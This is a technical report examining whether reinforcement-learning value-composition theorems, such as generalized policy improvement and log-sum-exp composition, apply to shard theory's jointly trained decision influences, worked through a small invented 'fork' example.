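# Do value composition theorems apply to decision influences trained jointly by one reward?

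## The question and the concepts it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and changes so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. It often learns scores for its actions as well. Researchers have long wanted to combine the scores an agent learned on two tasks and get sensible behaviour on both without more training. A composition theorem gives the quality of the combined behaviour, or at least a bound on it.

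Shard theory is a research programme about how trained agents, including people, come to have values. Its proponents hold that a single agent contains many separate influences on its decisions, each active only in some situations, and that one reward signal shaped them all. If they are right, the agent's choices also come from combining learned scores, and the theorems might apply to it. Nobody seems to have published on whether they do.

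### Rewards, policies and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. The reward is the number it receives for an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, so each reward is multiplied by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

These pieces define the value function, or Q-function. For a policy π it is

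Q^π(s, a) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the agent takes action a in state s, follows π from then on, and collects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. A value function therefore belongs to a reward and a policy together, and changing either one can change the numbers. The optimal value function, Q*, is the value function of the best policy for a given reward. When each action has a certain outcome, it satisfies a simple recursion:

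Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that follows. An agent that has Q* does not need to look ahead. It can pick the action with the highest score, because the score already includes the future.

In a small invented example called the fork, there are two goods, A and B. The agent's reward is the amount of A plus the amount of B, and the discount is 0.9.

| Action in the first state | What follows | True value |
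|---|---|---|
| L | One unit of A, then the end | 1 |
| R | One unit of B, then the end | 1 |
| M | A second state, where the agent may take one unit of A or one of B, not both | 0.9 |

M gives no immediate reward. The most the agent can get in the second state is 1, which is worth 0.9 after one step of discounting. Waiting has no benefit, so a good agent chooses L or R, with no preference between them, and does not choose M.

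How much M is worth in A alone depends on the policy. If the agent will take A in the second state, M is worth 0.9 units of A; if it will take B, M is worth 0; if it will toss a coin, M is worth 0.45. The optimal value function for A gives 0.9, because the best policy for A would take A. A shared-policy value function gives M's value in A under the policy the whole agent actually has. Much of what follows depends on this difference, which is like the difference between what an option could do for my health and what it will do, given how I behave.

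### Adding scores and taking the highest

In this report, a component is any function that scores actions and works alongside others to choose one. There are two common ways to combine components. For each action, the agent can either add up the components' scores or keep only the highest one. It then chooses the action with the largest result.

Adding the components makes sense when they measure different goods that the agent can collect together. Taking their maximum makes sense when they describe alternative courses of action, of which the agent will follow one. For L in the fork, a component for A gives a score of 1 and a component for B gives 0, so the sum and the maximum are both 1. M can get a positive score from both components, and the sum then exceeds the maximum, although the agent will leave the second state with only one good.

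Generalized policy improvement, the main result about taking the maximum, requires every component to be a value function for the current reward. The results about sums assume separately optimized components, each the optimal value function for its own reward.

### What shard theorists claim

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022. Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025) quotes their definition of a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A reinforcement event is a moment when reward strengthens something in the agent. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to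 the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence that becomes active in similar situations later.

Credit assignment is the step that determines which computations to strengthen, and it matters here because it is where a single reward reaches several influences. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. It suggests that the brain could use a crude rule that strengthens whatever computations ran in the last 30 seconds, minus those that were running just before. This rule would strengthen the computation that spotted a bright red disk, the one that reached for it, and any random twitch that occurred at the time. Most of the twitches don't last, because they don't keep leading to reward. But the rule doesn't identify which computation deserved the credit, and no computation has its own reward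 signal.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values" and denied that it is what the agent values. Pope described the influences as something like little classifiers that detect particular situations, outside the agent or in its own thinking, and bias what it does or thinks next. The interview's example of someone who hides the Oreos to stay fit shows why context matters. An agent with one fixed utility for Oreos and another for fitness would gain nothing from hiding them, because it could simply weigh the two. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an influence that is otherwise idle, and if other influences, active during calmer reflection, steer the person away from seeing one.

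Two further claims bear on composition. Both are among the nine theses in forum contributor LawrenceC's summary of the programme, which are the starting point for the 2026 thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* The first is that active shards "bid for plans" in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped. "Bid" is a metaphor for whatever a shard does to make some plans more likely than others. The second is that value formation is very path dependent, meaning that an agent's eventual values depend heavily on the order of its early experiences.

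The fork shows how path dependence can arise. Suppose the agent starts with a score of 0 for every action and always chooses the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. If it tries L first, it receives 1, the score for L rises above 0, and it takes L forever after. An identical agent that tries R first takes R forever. Both agents have the same reward function and behave optimally, but neither learns anything about the good it never reached. Agents that explore more would learn more, and it is still an open question how path dependent realistic training is.

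In *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, Baker criticizes shard theory for having "no way of attaching numbers to its concepts", which makes it hard to prove any shard-theoretic explanation wrong. Baker proposes a table of bidding power, which lists how many bids each shard has in each context. In the example, one shard pushes toward doughnuts and another toward being thin. With a doughnut in the room, the doughnut shard has 10 bids and the thinness shard has 1. With a doughnut next door, they have 5 and 1; with a mirror in the room, 1 and 10; and in an unremarkable room, 1 each. Baker leaves open how to combine bids when two of these contexts hold at once. If there is a doughnut in the room and another next door, adding gives the doughnut shard 15 bids and multiplying gives it 50, and perhaps a second doughnut should count for less than the first. Baker thought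 this should be settled by experiments in a small grid world of rooms, doughnuts and mirrors.

### A minimal formula

The following formula is about the least that would turn these claims into something a theorem could apply to. It condenses statements by several shard theorists, and none of them offers it as the definition of a shard:

logit(s, a) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) · fᵢ(s, a)

A logit is the score a network gives an action before it converts its scores into probabilities. The sum runs over the agent's influences, which are components trained together by the same reward. The function fᵢ gives influence i's scores for actions. The gate gᵢ(s) measures how strongly influence i is active in state s. When the gate is near 0, the influence has little effect in that state, whatever its scores. Baker's bidding power is a gate in this sense.

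The softmax is the usual way to turn logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. If the logits in the fork equaled the true values of 1, 1 and 0.9, the agent would choose L and R about 34 percent of the time each and M about 31 percent. Multiplying all three logits by ten would change these figures to about 42, 42 and 16 percent. The ranking of the actions stays the same, but the probabilities also depend on the sizes of the logits.

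Suppose an agent has one influence that scores L at 1 and R at 0, and another that scores R at 1 and L at 0. With both gates at 1, L and R tie, as they should. If a smell of A in the first state closes the gate on the influence that favours R, the logit for R falls to 0 and the agent becomes more likely to choose L, even though the rewards from the goods haven't changed. So a context-dependent influence can change behaviour without any change in value.

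The formula also fits any policy that gives every action some probability, since a single influence can have a gate that is always 1 and scores equal to the logarithms of the probabilities. To say anything about a real agent, one has to add that the influences are few, that their gates are mostly closed, or that their scores stay the same across contexts. Baker's test, given in the discussion under the post, adds a similar restriction. A proposed set of shards is refuted if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does, or if the only function that works is in effect a list of the agent's action in every situation.

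### Support and resistance

The closest match in the shard literature is *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, which describes the gated sum in words. In the version of the theory described there, each reinforced computation becomes active only in contexts that resemble the one in which reward strengthened it. Several may be active at once, and they run largely independently. Each produces large log probabilities for the actions it favours, and the last layer of the network adds these together and applies a softmax. The post does not endorse this version. On whether networks really work this way, it says "I don't know" and recommends opening some up and looking.

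Millidge's *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2023) reaches a similar picture from machine learning. Shards become loosely coupled subnetworks, each implementing some behaviour that reward has favoured. A subnetwork is more active the more the present state resembles past rewarded ones, and the subnetworks compete through a softmax or something like it. Millidge treats this as an empirical hypothesis and describes ways it could be false. Most of the network's computation might happen on the input side, where it classifies the situation and selects a response before translating that response into movements. Or the network might be one big circuit, in which each reward changes the whole circuit and so slightly alters the probabilities of all options. The evidence at the time was mixed. In Inception V1, an image-recognition network, features in higher layers depend on a great many lower-layer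 features and do not separate neatly. In transformers, the networks behind language models, researchers had isolated circuits for particular jobs. Almost no one had examined the internals of reasonably large networks trained by reinforcement, which are the ones that matter here.

If the one-big-circuit view is right, we can still write the logits as a sum, but the terms will not correspond to anything that training built or an experimenter could remove. This seems to be the most serious threat to the formula.

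Bids for plans cause a different problem. A commenter under Millidge's post understood the theory to allow bids for both actions and plans. The sight of a lollipop might directly trigger licking, while other shards bid for control of a local search process, which then finds the plan that scores best across the competing shards. The sum applies unchanged to direct bids. With a search in between, the shards' scores apply to plans or outcomes, and the search produces the scores for individual actions. One could apply the formula to whole plans instead of actions, but this assumes that the search finds the best-scoring plan.

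In Udell's account, shards can also negotiate. Small ones are close to reflexes, but large ones can model one another and scheme. For example, someone who dislikes their own egotism turns down an offer from a top law school because going there would feed it. The gated sum can represent that choice, since refusing the offer is an action like any other and can have a high score. But it doesn't capture how the score depends on what the other shards would do later. Changing one influence also changes the correct scores for the rest, so we can't treat the terms as independent parts.

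Drori proposes looking for shards instead in the changes that training makes to a network's parameters. The method is to collect the updates from a reinforcement learning run and train a sparse autoencoder on them, which is a network that learns to rebuild each input from a small number of recurring directions. Each direction is a shard. Drori admits that the definitions are somewhat arbitrary and were chosen because they could be turned into code. The effects of these shards on the logits need not add up, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For small updates they would add up approximately, because the output is close to linear over small parameter changes. So this definition and the gated sum may agree about light fine-tuning but disagree about long training.

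A commenter in the 2026 thread thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but that smarter and more reflective systems may become coherent maximizers of some goal. In the formula, one influence would then have its gate open everywhere and the others would have faded, leaving nothing to compose.

The gated sum is therefore a working assumption, and it favors the theorems more than most of the alternatives would. If the theorems fail under this assumption, they are unlikely to do better under a shard theory that includes schemers and planners.

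### The mismatch

A composition theorem starts from value functions, each defined for a particular reward and policy, but an influence comes with no reward or policy attached. Suppose an agent trained on the fork develops one influence that favours L and another that favours R. These can't be assumed to be value functions for A and for B, because the training signal was always A plus B and didn't indicate which good the agent had just received. Each influence was trained alongside whatever else was active when the reward came, and what it learned about M depended on what the whole agent went on to do in the second state.

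Adding a constant to every score in a state also affects logits and values differently. Adding 5 to every logit in a state doesn't change the agent's behavior there, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every value in the second state of the fork makes M worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, which is more than L or R. This is because values in one state constrain values in the states that lead to it, whereas logits have no such constraint unless something in the training happens to impose it.

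Shard theorists disagree about how value-like the influences are. Udell describes a utility function too large for a brain to hold, which the brain approximates with a few shards, each standing for one term. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would come close to maximizing the blend of these terms. Baker's shards bid for whatever they expect to achieve their ends, and when a reader asked whether shards were supposed to be reasonably farsighted expected-utility maximizers, the answer was "Basically, yes." This is close to what the theorems about sums require. Pope takes nearly the opposite view on AXRP, saying that the scores of the learned classifiers in a brain "are not utility" and that nobody would want brain surgery to raise them. Pope also used to think that shards would strike every mutually beneficial bargain, but dropped this view because it would require predicting every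 context the agent will ever be in and weighting each shard accordingly, which probably takes far too much computation. When asked whether a single shard can both propose plans and judge them, Pope declined to answer, citing a lack of evidence for preferring one framework over another.

A composition theorem whose proof never uses separate training still applies when one reward has trained all the components together, provided the components are value functions of the kind the theorem names. If the proof needs each component to be optimal for its own reward, whether the theorem applies depends on what joint training does to an influence, and in particular on whether anything in the result can properly be called a value.

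## Generalized policy improvement and what it requires of its components

The basic theorem of generalized policy improvement, or GPI, requires each component to be the value of an actual policy, whether good or bad. Researchers usually apply GPI to policies that an agent learned on separate tasks, and many people have concluded that each component must be optimal for some task. An influence shaped by a shared reward would fail that requirement, but the theorem doesn't impose it. It is still not obvious that such an influence is the value of a policy.

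(The same three letters also stand for generalized policy iteration, the broad pattern of alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Here GPI always means the rule for combining several policies.)

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced generalized policy improvement (GPI) and a way of storing values so that using GPI takes little computation.

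### Successor features

The setting is an environment that stays the same while the reward changes. Suppose that each step has a few measurable features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is the list of features of the step from s to s′, and w is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. In the fork, the features are the units of A and the units of B that the agent has just received. The reward A plus B has weights (1, 1), and a reward for A alone has weights (1, 0). Barreto and colleagues compare the weights to an animal's needs: water becomes more desirable when the animal is thirsty, although the world works as before. Any reward can be written this way, since one of the features could be the reward itself.

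The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect:

ψ^π(s, a) = the expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

where the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The weights are the same at every step, so we can apply them once, to the totals:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

This table gives the successor features for the fork, written as (units of A, units of B), under two policies that differ in the second state.

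| Action in the first state | If the agent will take A in the second state | If it will take B there |
|---|---|---|
| L | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| R | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| M | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) |

With weights (1, 1), M is worth 0.9 under either policy. With weights (1, 0), it is worth 0.9 under one policy and 0 under the other, as before. Recalculating the values for new weights takes only another multiplication and no new experience. An agent with successor features can therefore work out how an old policy would do on a new reward without running the policy again.

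Successor features satisfy the same kind of recursion as a value function, with features in place of rewards, so the usual methods for learning values work for them too. Finding the weights is easier, because it only requires predicting the reward from the features.

### The rule and its guarantee

Ordinary policy improvement goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. Given the value function of any policy, choosing the action with the highest value in each state gives a new policy that is at least as good as the old one in every state.

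GPI does the same with several policies at once. The agent evaluates all of them for the current reward. For each action it keeps the highest value that any of the policies gives, and it chooses the action for which this number is largest:

π(s) = an action a that maximizes max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a)

Theorem 1 of Barreto and colleagues also allows for errors in the values. Let π₁, …, πₙ be n policies, and let Q̃₁, …, Q̃ₙ be approximations of their value functions such that

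|Q^πᵢ(s, a) − Q̃ᵢ(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state s, action a and index i.

If π chooses in each state an action that maximizes max over i of Q̃ᵢ(s, a), then for every s and a

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

When the values are exact, ε is 0 and the new policy does at least as well as the best of the old ones from any starting point. This guarantee isn't obvious, because the maximum of several value functions is in general not the value function of any policy. The new policy can also beat all the old ones. If one policy is best in the north of a building and another in the south, the agent can follow whichever is better where it stands.

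The statement doesn't restrict the n policies. They needn't be optimal for any task, or even good. The statement also doesn't involve successor features. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that these are only an efficient way to get the values that GPI compares.

The rule works well in practice. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused its old policies probabilistically. That agent earned about twice as much as an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learned each task from scratch.

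### Where optimality comes in

Theorem 1 compares the new policy only with its components. To say how far it falls short of the best possible policy, one has to assume more, and Theorem 2 does. Its tasks all share one environment and one set of features and differ only in their weights. Each component policy πⱼ* is optimal for its own task, with weights wⱼ. The agent now faces a task with weights wᵢ, has estimated the value of every πⱼ* for that task to within ε, and follows the GPI policy π. If φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector φ(s, a), then for every s and a

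Qᵢ*(s, a) − Qᵢ^π(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · (φ_max · min over j of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where Qᵢ* is the optimal value function for the present task and Qᵢ^π is the value function of π there. The minimum picks out the solved task whose weights are closest to the new ones. An agent that has solved a very similar task, and whose estimates are accurate, will do almost as well as possible.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed the assumption that every reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Their result covers any tasks that have the same states, actions, dynamics and discount. Let r be the reward the agent really faces, and let rᵢ be a reference reward for which it has estimated the component policies' values to within ε. Each component policy is optimal for some reward rⱼ. Then

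‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · (‖r − rᵢ‖ + min over j of ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

where Q* and Q^π are values for r, and each pair of bars stands for the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term is the price of evaluating the policies for the wrong reward. If r is itself a weighted sum of the features, the reference can be r, this term is 0, and the earlier theorem comes back. The optimal policies are still there. What the extension drops is the shared features, and even these remain useful in practice, because without them the agent needs some other quick way to evaluate its old policies.

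Composition therefore needs optimal components under Theorem 2 but not under Theorem 1. Published descriptions of GPI make the two easy to confuse. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) restates GPI as a lemma about policies that are optimal for their tasks, which is correct but narrower than the original. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls the policies "potentially optimal" and requires the new weights to be a combination of the training tasks' weights, a condition that Theorem 1 does not have. Barreto and colleagues (2018) state explicitly that the policies can be arbitrary, but then assume "for the sake of the argument" that they solve earlier tasks.

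Even optimal components don't guarantee good behaviour. Barreto and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room full of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, where each basic task rewarded picking up objects of certain types. The agent did well almost at once on new mixtures of these rewards, including some that penalised picking up certain objects. But they note that if all the basic rewards had been negative, the best policy in every task would have been to stand still. Each component would then be optimal, yet GPI could hardly produce a good policy for collecting anything. Theorem 1 would still hold, but it would guarantee only a result no worse than standing still.

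### GPI on the fork

The best policy for A alone takes L, and would take A if it reached the second state. The best policy for B alone takes R, and would take B there. For the reward A plus B, both policies give L, R and M their true values, so the maximum does too. GPI therefore correctly chooses L or R.

The values have to be for the current reward. In the fork, if B becomes harmful and the weights change to (1, −1), L is worth 1 and R is worth −1 under both policies, so GPI chooses L. If the agent instead kept each policy's old scores, which count only that policy's own good, R would still score 1 from the component for B. R would then tie with L, and the agent would take the harmful good half the time.

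The guaranteed performance is much worse than the actual performance. The current weights are (1, 1), and the nearest solved task has weights (1, 0) or (0, 1), at a distance of 1. The longest feature vector also has length 1. With γ = 0.9, Theorem 2 limits the loss to (2 / 0.1) × 1 = 20. The total reward available is only 1 and the actual loss is 0, so the bound is not useful here. The 2018 version of the bound also gives 20.

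Theorem 1 does better when the values are exact, since it guarantees the full prize of 1. But if the values can be wrong by 0.05, the penalty is 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1, and the guarantee drops to 0, even though no policy in the fork earns less than 0.9. At worst, such errors lower the estimates for L and R to 0.95 and raise the estimate for M to 0.95. The three actions then tie, and the agent may choose M and lose 0.1. The bound is ten times larger because it has to cover environments where the agent makes a mistake like this at every step. It can lose up to 2ε each time, and at this discount the weights of an endless series of steps add up to ten.

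Errors in successor features can matter even more because the weights multiply them. If both features of M are wrong by 0.05 in the same direction, its value for weights (1, 1) is wrong by 0.1, and the penalty doubles to 2. In *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Kim try to improve transfer by bounding such errors more tightly.

Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, give a tighter bound on the shortfall when the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones with non-negative weights. The optimal value for the new reward is then at most the same weighted sum of the old tasks' optimal values. In the fork, this ceiling is 1 + 1 = 2. Either old policy already earns 1, so the agent could be missing at most 1 instead of 20. In a grid world with 12 basic tasks, their ceiling was far below the one from Theorem 2. They also show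 that Theorem 2 is close to the best possible bound that uses only the reward functions. Their bound also uses the optimal values, so it requires more of the components than Theorem 1 does.

### Whether an influence qualifies

Theorem 1 requires each component to approximate the value of some actual policy under the current reward. The current-reward condition is easier to meet for an agent of the kind shard theorists describe than for one assembled from separate tasks. The first agent has only ever had one reward, so its components' values don't need to be converted from another. It is harder to identify a policy whose value each component approximates.

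The obvious candidate for the policy that each influence evaluates is the one the whole agent follows. Suppose every influence approximates the value of that policy for the whole reward. The maximum of several copies of one function is the same function, so GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement. The gated sum gives the same best action, provided that no gate is negative and at least one is open, because multiplying a value function by a positive number doesn't change which action ranks highest. (None of these papers discusses gates, but this follows directly.) The theorem applies here, but composition adds nothing, since any one influence would be enough.

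If the copies are imperfect, taking the maximum is slightly worse than using one at random, in that it favours whichever copy overestimates most. Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated component can determine what a GPI agent does. In their experiments, they kept updating whichever component had produced the maximum so that such an error would not last.

GPI becomes interesting when the influences are values of different policies. An influence that favours A would then have to predict the total reward the agent would get by pursuing A from the current state onward, including reward from any B it happened to pick up. To learn this from experience, a learning algorithm needs the action the A-seeking policy would take in the next state, which may differ from the action the agent took. The algorithm of Barreto and colleagues can compute that action because it stores each component's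 task weights. An influence in a shard theorist's agent has no stored task weights. If an influence is often the only one active, and so decides the action alone, it would perhaps come close to the value of its own policy in those situations. That wouldn't explain its scores in other situations.

Components that share a network can still be combined by GPI. In the 2018 agent, one set of layers processed the images, and separate blocks on top computed the features and each policy's successor features. Barreto and colleagues trained the whole network end to end, and the components chose actions together by GPI during training. But each component belonged to a task with its own reward.

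They had also found that learning features and successor features at the same time was unstable. The features set the targets for the successor features, which in turn affect how the agent acts and therefore the data it learns the features from. They solved this by using the basic tasks' rewards as the features, so that the successor features became ordinary value functions for those rewards. An agent with a single reward can't do this. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) describes similar trouble when a network learns features, successor features and task weights together, including unstable estimates and task weights that collapse into fewer dimensions. These problems make ε larger, but it is still clear which policy each component in these systems is supposed to describe.

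The remaining possibility is that an influence isn't the value of any policy. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) describes which assignments of values to states a policy can achieve. In a finite environment, these assignments form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have dents and cross itself. For the fork, the polytope is a line segment, because the second state is always worth 1 and the first is worth between 0.9 and 1, depending on how often the agent chooses M. Under the reward A plus B, the actions L and R are worth 1 and M is worth 0.9, whatever the policy.

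An influence that scores L at 1 and the other actions at 0 is therefore not a value function for this reward. Its error is 1, at R, and the penalty in Theorem 1 is 20. Yet if we combine it with a second influence that scores R at 1 and the others at 0, the maximum is 1 for L, 1 for R and 0 for M. The agent then chooses correctly, although the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

A function outside the set of achievable values can still come with a guarantee. *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly applies the recursion for Q*, can pass through functions that belong to no policy. Theory shows that the algorithm's error still shrinks with every round. No such result exists for an influence, so ε has no known bound and Theorem 1 gives no usable guarantee.

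The proof of Theorem 1 needs a slightly weaker condition than the statement suggests. For each action, only the highest score has to be within ε of the highest true value, so a component that scores too low does no harm if another is accurate. This seems to suit gated influences when the true values are positive, because a closed gate turns a positive score into 0 and leaves the decision to the others. If the true values are negative, however, a score of 0 is too high. Suppose each good in the fork reduced the agent's reward by 1 instead of increasing it. L and R would be worth −1 and M would be worth −0.9. An inactive influence would score all three at 0, which is higher than every accurate score, so the agent would choose at random.

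Adding a constant to all of one influence's scores in a state causes a similar problem. It doesn't change the softmax's output, but adding 5, for example, can make that influence's score the highest for every action in that state. Anyone applying GPI to influences taken from a policy network would first have to put their scores on a common scale, and the network's behaviour alone can't determine that scale.

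GPI also assumes that a single decision-maker applies the rule. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies teams in which each agent applies GPI to its own stored policies. It proves that the team can do worse than every joint policy in the library, even when each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Each agent estimates values as if its teammates will behave as they used to, but they are changing their behaviour too. In a grid world where two agents competed for the same region, per-agent GPI earned 38.8 when collisions were impossible and 7.1 when agents heading for the same cell always collided. Switching the whole team to one stored joint policy earned about 31 in both cases.

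The gated sum combines the influences' scores before the agent acts, so there is still one decision-maker and this failure doesn't arise. It could arise in an agent whose influences control different parts of its behaviour, for example if one controls where it walks and another controls what it says.

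## Adding separately optimized value functions

GPI keeps the highest score for each action, but the gated sum adds the scores. The most general theorem about sums of separately optimized components is that the summed value is never too low, and is too high whenever the components' best policies later choose different actions.

### Why the sum is too high

Suppose the reward is A plus B, and let π be the best policy for this total. Expected rewards add, so the value of π is its value for A plus its value for B. But π can't collect more A than the best policy for A does, or more B than the best policy for B. Therefore

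Q*_(A+B)(s, a) = Q_A^π(s, a) + Q_B^π(s, a) ≤ Q_A*(s, a) + Q_B*(s, a)

The optimal value for A is what the agent would get if the component for A controlled every later choice. The optimal value for B is correct only if the component for B has that control instead. When the two favour different actions, the sum counts rewards that the agent can't collect together. Nemecek and Parr's upper bound is this sum with weights on the rewards. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) derives the bound independently.

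On the fork, the separate optima give these scores:

| Action in the first state | Optimal value for A | Optimal value for B | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The sum picks M, and the agent gets 0.9 instead of 1. (None of the papers works through the fork, but the numbers here and below follow from their formulas.)

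The loss is small only because the delay is short. If M postponed the goods by six steps instead of one, it would still score 2 × 0.9⁶, or 1.06, and the agent would get 0.53. The loss is greater if M leads back to the first state. Each component still scores M at 0.9, because the agent could take that component's good on the next visit. So the agent chooses M on every visit and never collects anything.

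Adding separately optimized value functions thus biases an agent toward keeping options open, and the bias grows with the number of goods. Baker's farsighted shards would produce the same bias if their bids were optimal values for their own ends and the agent simply added them.

The sum is exact when the best policy for the total is also best for each component from the next state on. If the agent could take both goods in the second state, M would be worth 1.8. Adding is also exact when there is only one decision, because there are no later choices on which the components' best policies could differ. This is why a product of separately tuned language models can be optimal for a weighted sum of their rewards, as *PoEM* (2026) shows.

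The weights have to be positive. If B is harmful and has a weight of −1, subtracting the optimal value for B from the one for A gives M a score of 0. This is too low, because the agent can go on to take A and get 0.9. The error occurs because the component for B was optimized for reaching B. A component trained to avoid B would score M at 0, and the sum would be the correct 0.9.

According to *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), there is no known way to get the true value in large problems with sparse rewards by optimizing a value function for each rewarded state separately and adding them along a sequence of those states.

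### Entropy regularization

Most of the exact results come from a slightly different setting, entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. The agent has a default policy π̄, often one that chooses every action equally often, and receives a penalty for departing from it. In each state, the penalty is a temperature τ times the average of log(π(a|s) / π̄(a|s)) over actions drawn from the agent's policy π. In the second state of the fork, always taking A instead of tossing a coin incurs a penalty of τ log 2, which is about 0.07 when τ is 0.1.

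The best policy under this penalty favors higher-value actions but keeps some randomness, choosing action a with probability proportional to π̄(a|s) · e^(Q*(s, a)/τ). If the default policy π̄ is uniform, the logits are the optimal values divided by τ, up to a constant in each state. The regularized case is therefore the closest to the gated sum, which also adds logits.

The value of a state becomes

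V*(s) = τ log Σₐ π̄(a|s) · e^(Q*(s, a)/τ)

which is a soft maximum. At low temperatures it is close to the highest action value in the state, and at high temperatures it is close to the average under the default policy.

### Adding exponentials instead of values

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, found a class of problems in which one can add solutions exactly. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly and pays for departing from the system's passive behaviour. If v(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x, define the desirability z(x) = e^(−v(x)). It satisfies

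z(x) = e^(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

where q is the cost of being in a state and p gives the passive probabilities. There is no maximum in this equation, only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. If several problems differ only in their final costs, and the final desirability of a new problem is a weighted sum of theirs, then its desirability is the same weighted sum in every state.

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for agents that choose actions. Their tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics. Every action has a certain outcome, there is no discount, and the rewards differ only in absorbing states, which end the episode. Suppose the new reward in those states is

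r(s, a) = τ log Σₖ wₖ · e^(rₖ(s, a)/τ)

with non-negative weights wₖ that add up to 1. Then the optimal values for the new task are

Q*(s, a) = τ log Σₖ wₖ · e^(Qₖ*(s, a)/τ)

in every state. This is the log-sum-exp formula. The proof works backward from the end of the episode, as Todorov's does: the exponentials combine linearly in the last step, so they also combine linearly in the step before. With a discount, each backward step would raise a sum to the power γ, and the argument would fail. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, later showed that the weights needn't add up to 1.

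To apply this to the fork, one can replace the discount with a 0.1 reduction in the reward for M. The true values of L, R and M are still 1, 1 and 0.9. With τ = 0.1, a uniform default policy and both weights equal to 1, the component for A gives values of 1, 0 and 0.83. The penalty in the second state lowers the value of M by 0.07. The component for B gives 0, 1 and 0.83. The formula combines the two components into 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90, which match the true values, while the plain sum gives 1, 1 and 1.66.

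So the exact rule is a soft maximum, not a sum. As the temperature falls to zero, it becomes the ordinary maximum, and the weights stop mattering. It also solves the task "A or B" rather than "A plus B", though the two tasks are the same on the fork because each ending gives only one good.

The rule also works with learned values. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained separate networks to collect particular items in a video game, each for 1.5 million steps. Taking the maximum of the scores for purple and for blue items made an agent go to the nearest item of either colour, with no further training. In an earlier version, *Will it Blend?* (2018), they also averaged the scores for blue items and for squares, hoping the agent would collect the blue square. Averaging ranks actions exactly as adding does. The agent did fairly well but behaved suboptimally near beige squares, where the averaged value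 had a misleading local peak. Haarnoja and colleagues had already proved that the averaged value is too high by at most a correction term that accumulates the divergence between the two components' policies over future states.

### Mixing probabilities and adding logits

Todorov also showed what the exact rule does to the policies. The combined policy is a weighted average of the component policies' probabilities, and component k has the weight

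mₖ(x) = wₖ · zₖ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ · zⱼ(x)

This weight depends on the state and is high where the agent is well placed to achieve that component's goal, so it's the nearest thing in these theorems to a shard's gate. In a simulation of arm movements, Todorov mixed the controllers for two targets. The arm went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could change targets if something pushed it on the way.

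The gated sum multiplies logits by its gates, whereas Todorov's weights multiply probabilities, and on the fork the two methods produce very different policies. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy for A chooses L about 84 percent of the time and M about 16 percent. The policy for B chooses R and M at the same rates. Averaging the two policies gives L and R 42 percent each and M 16 percent, which is optimal for the regularized task. Adding their logits gives M more than 99 percent, because M has a 16 percent chance under both policies, while L and R each have almost no chance under one of them.

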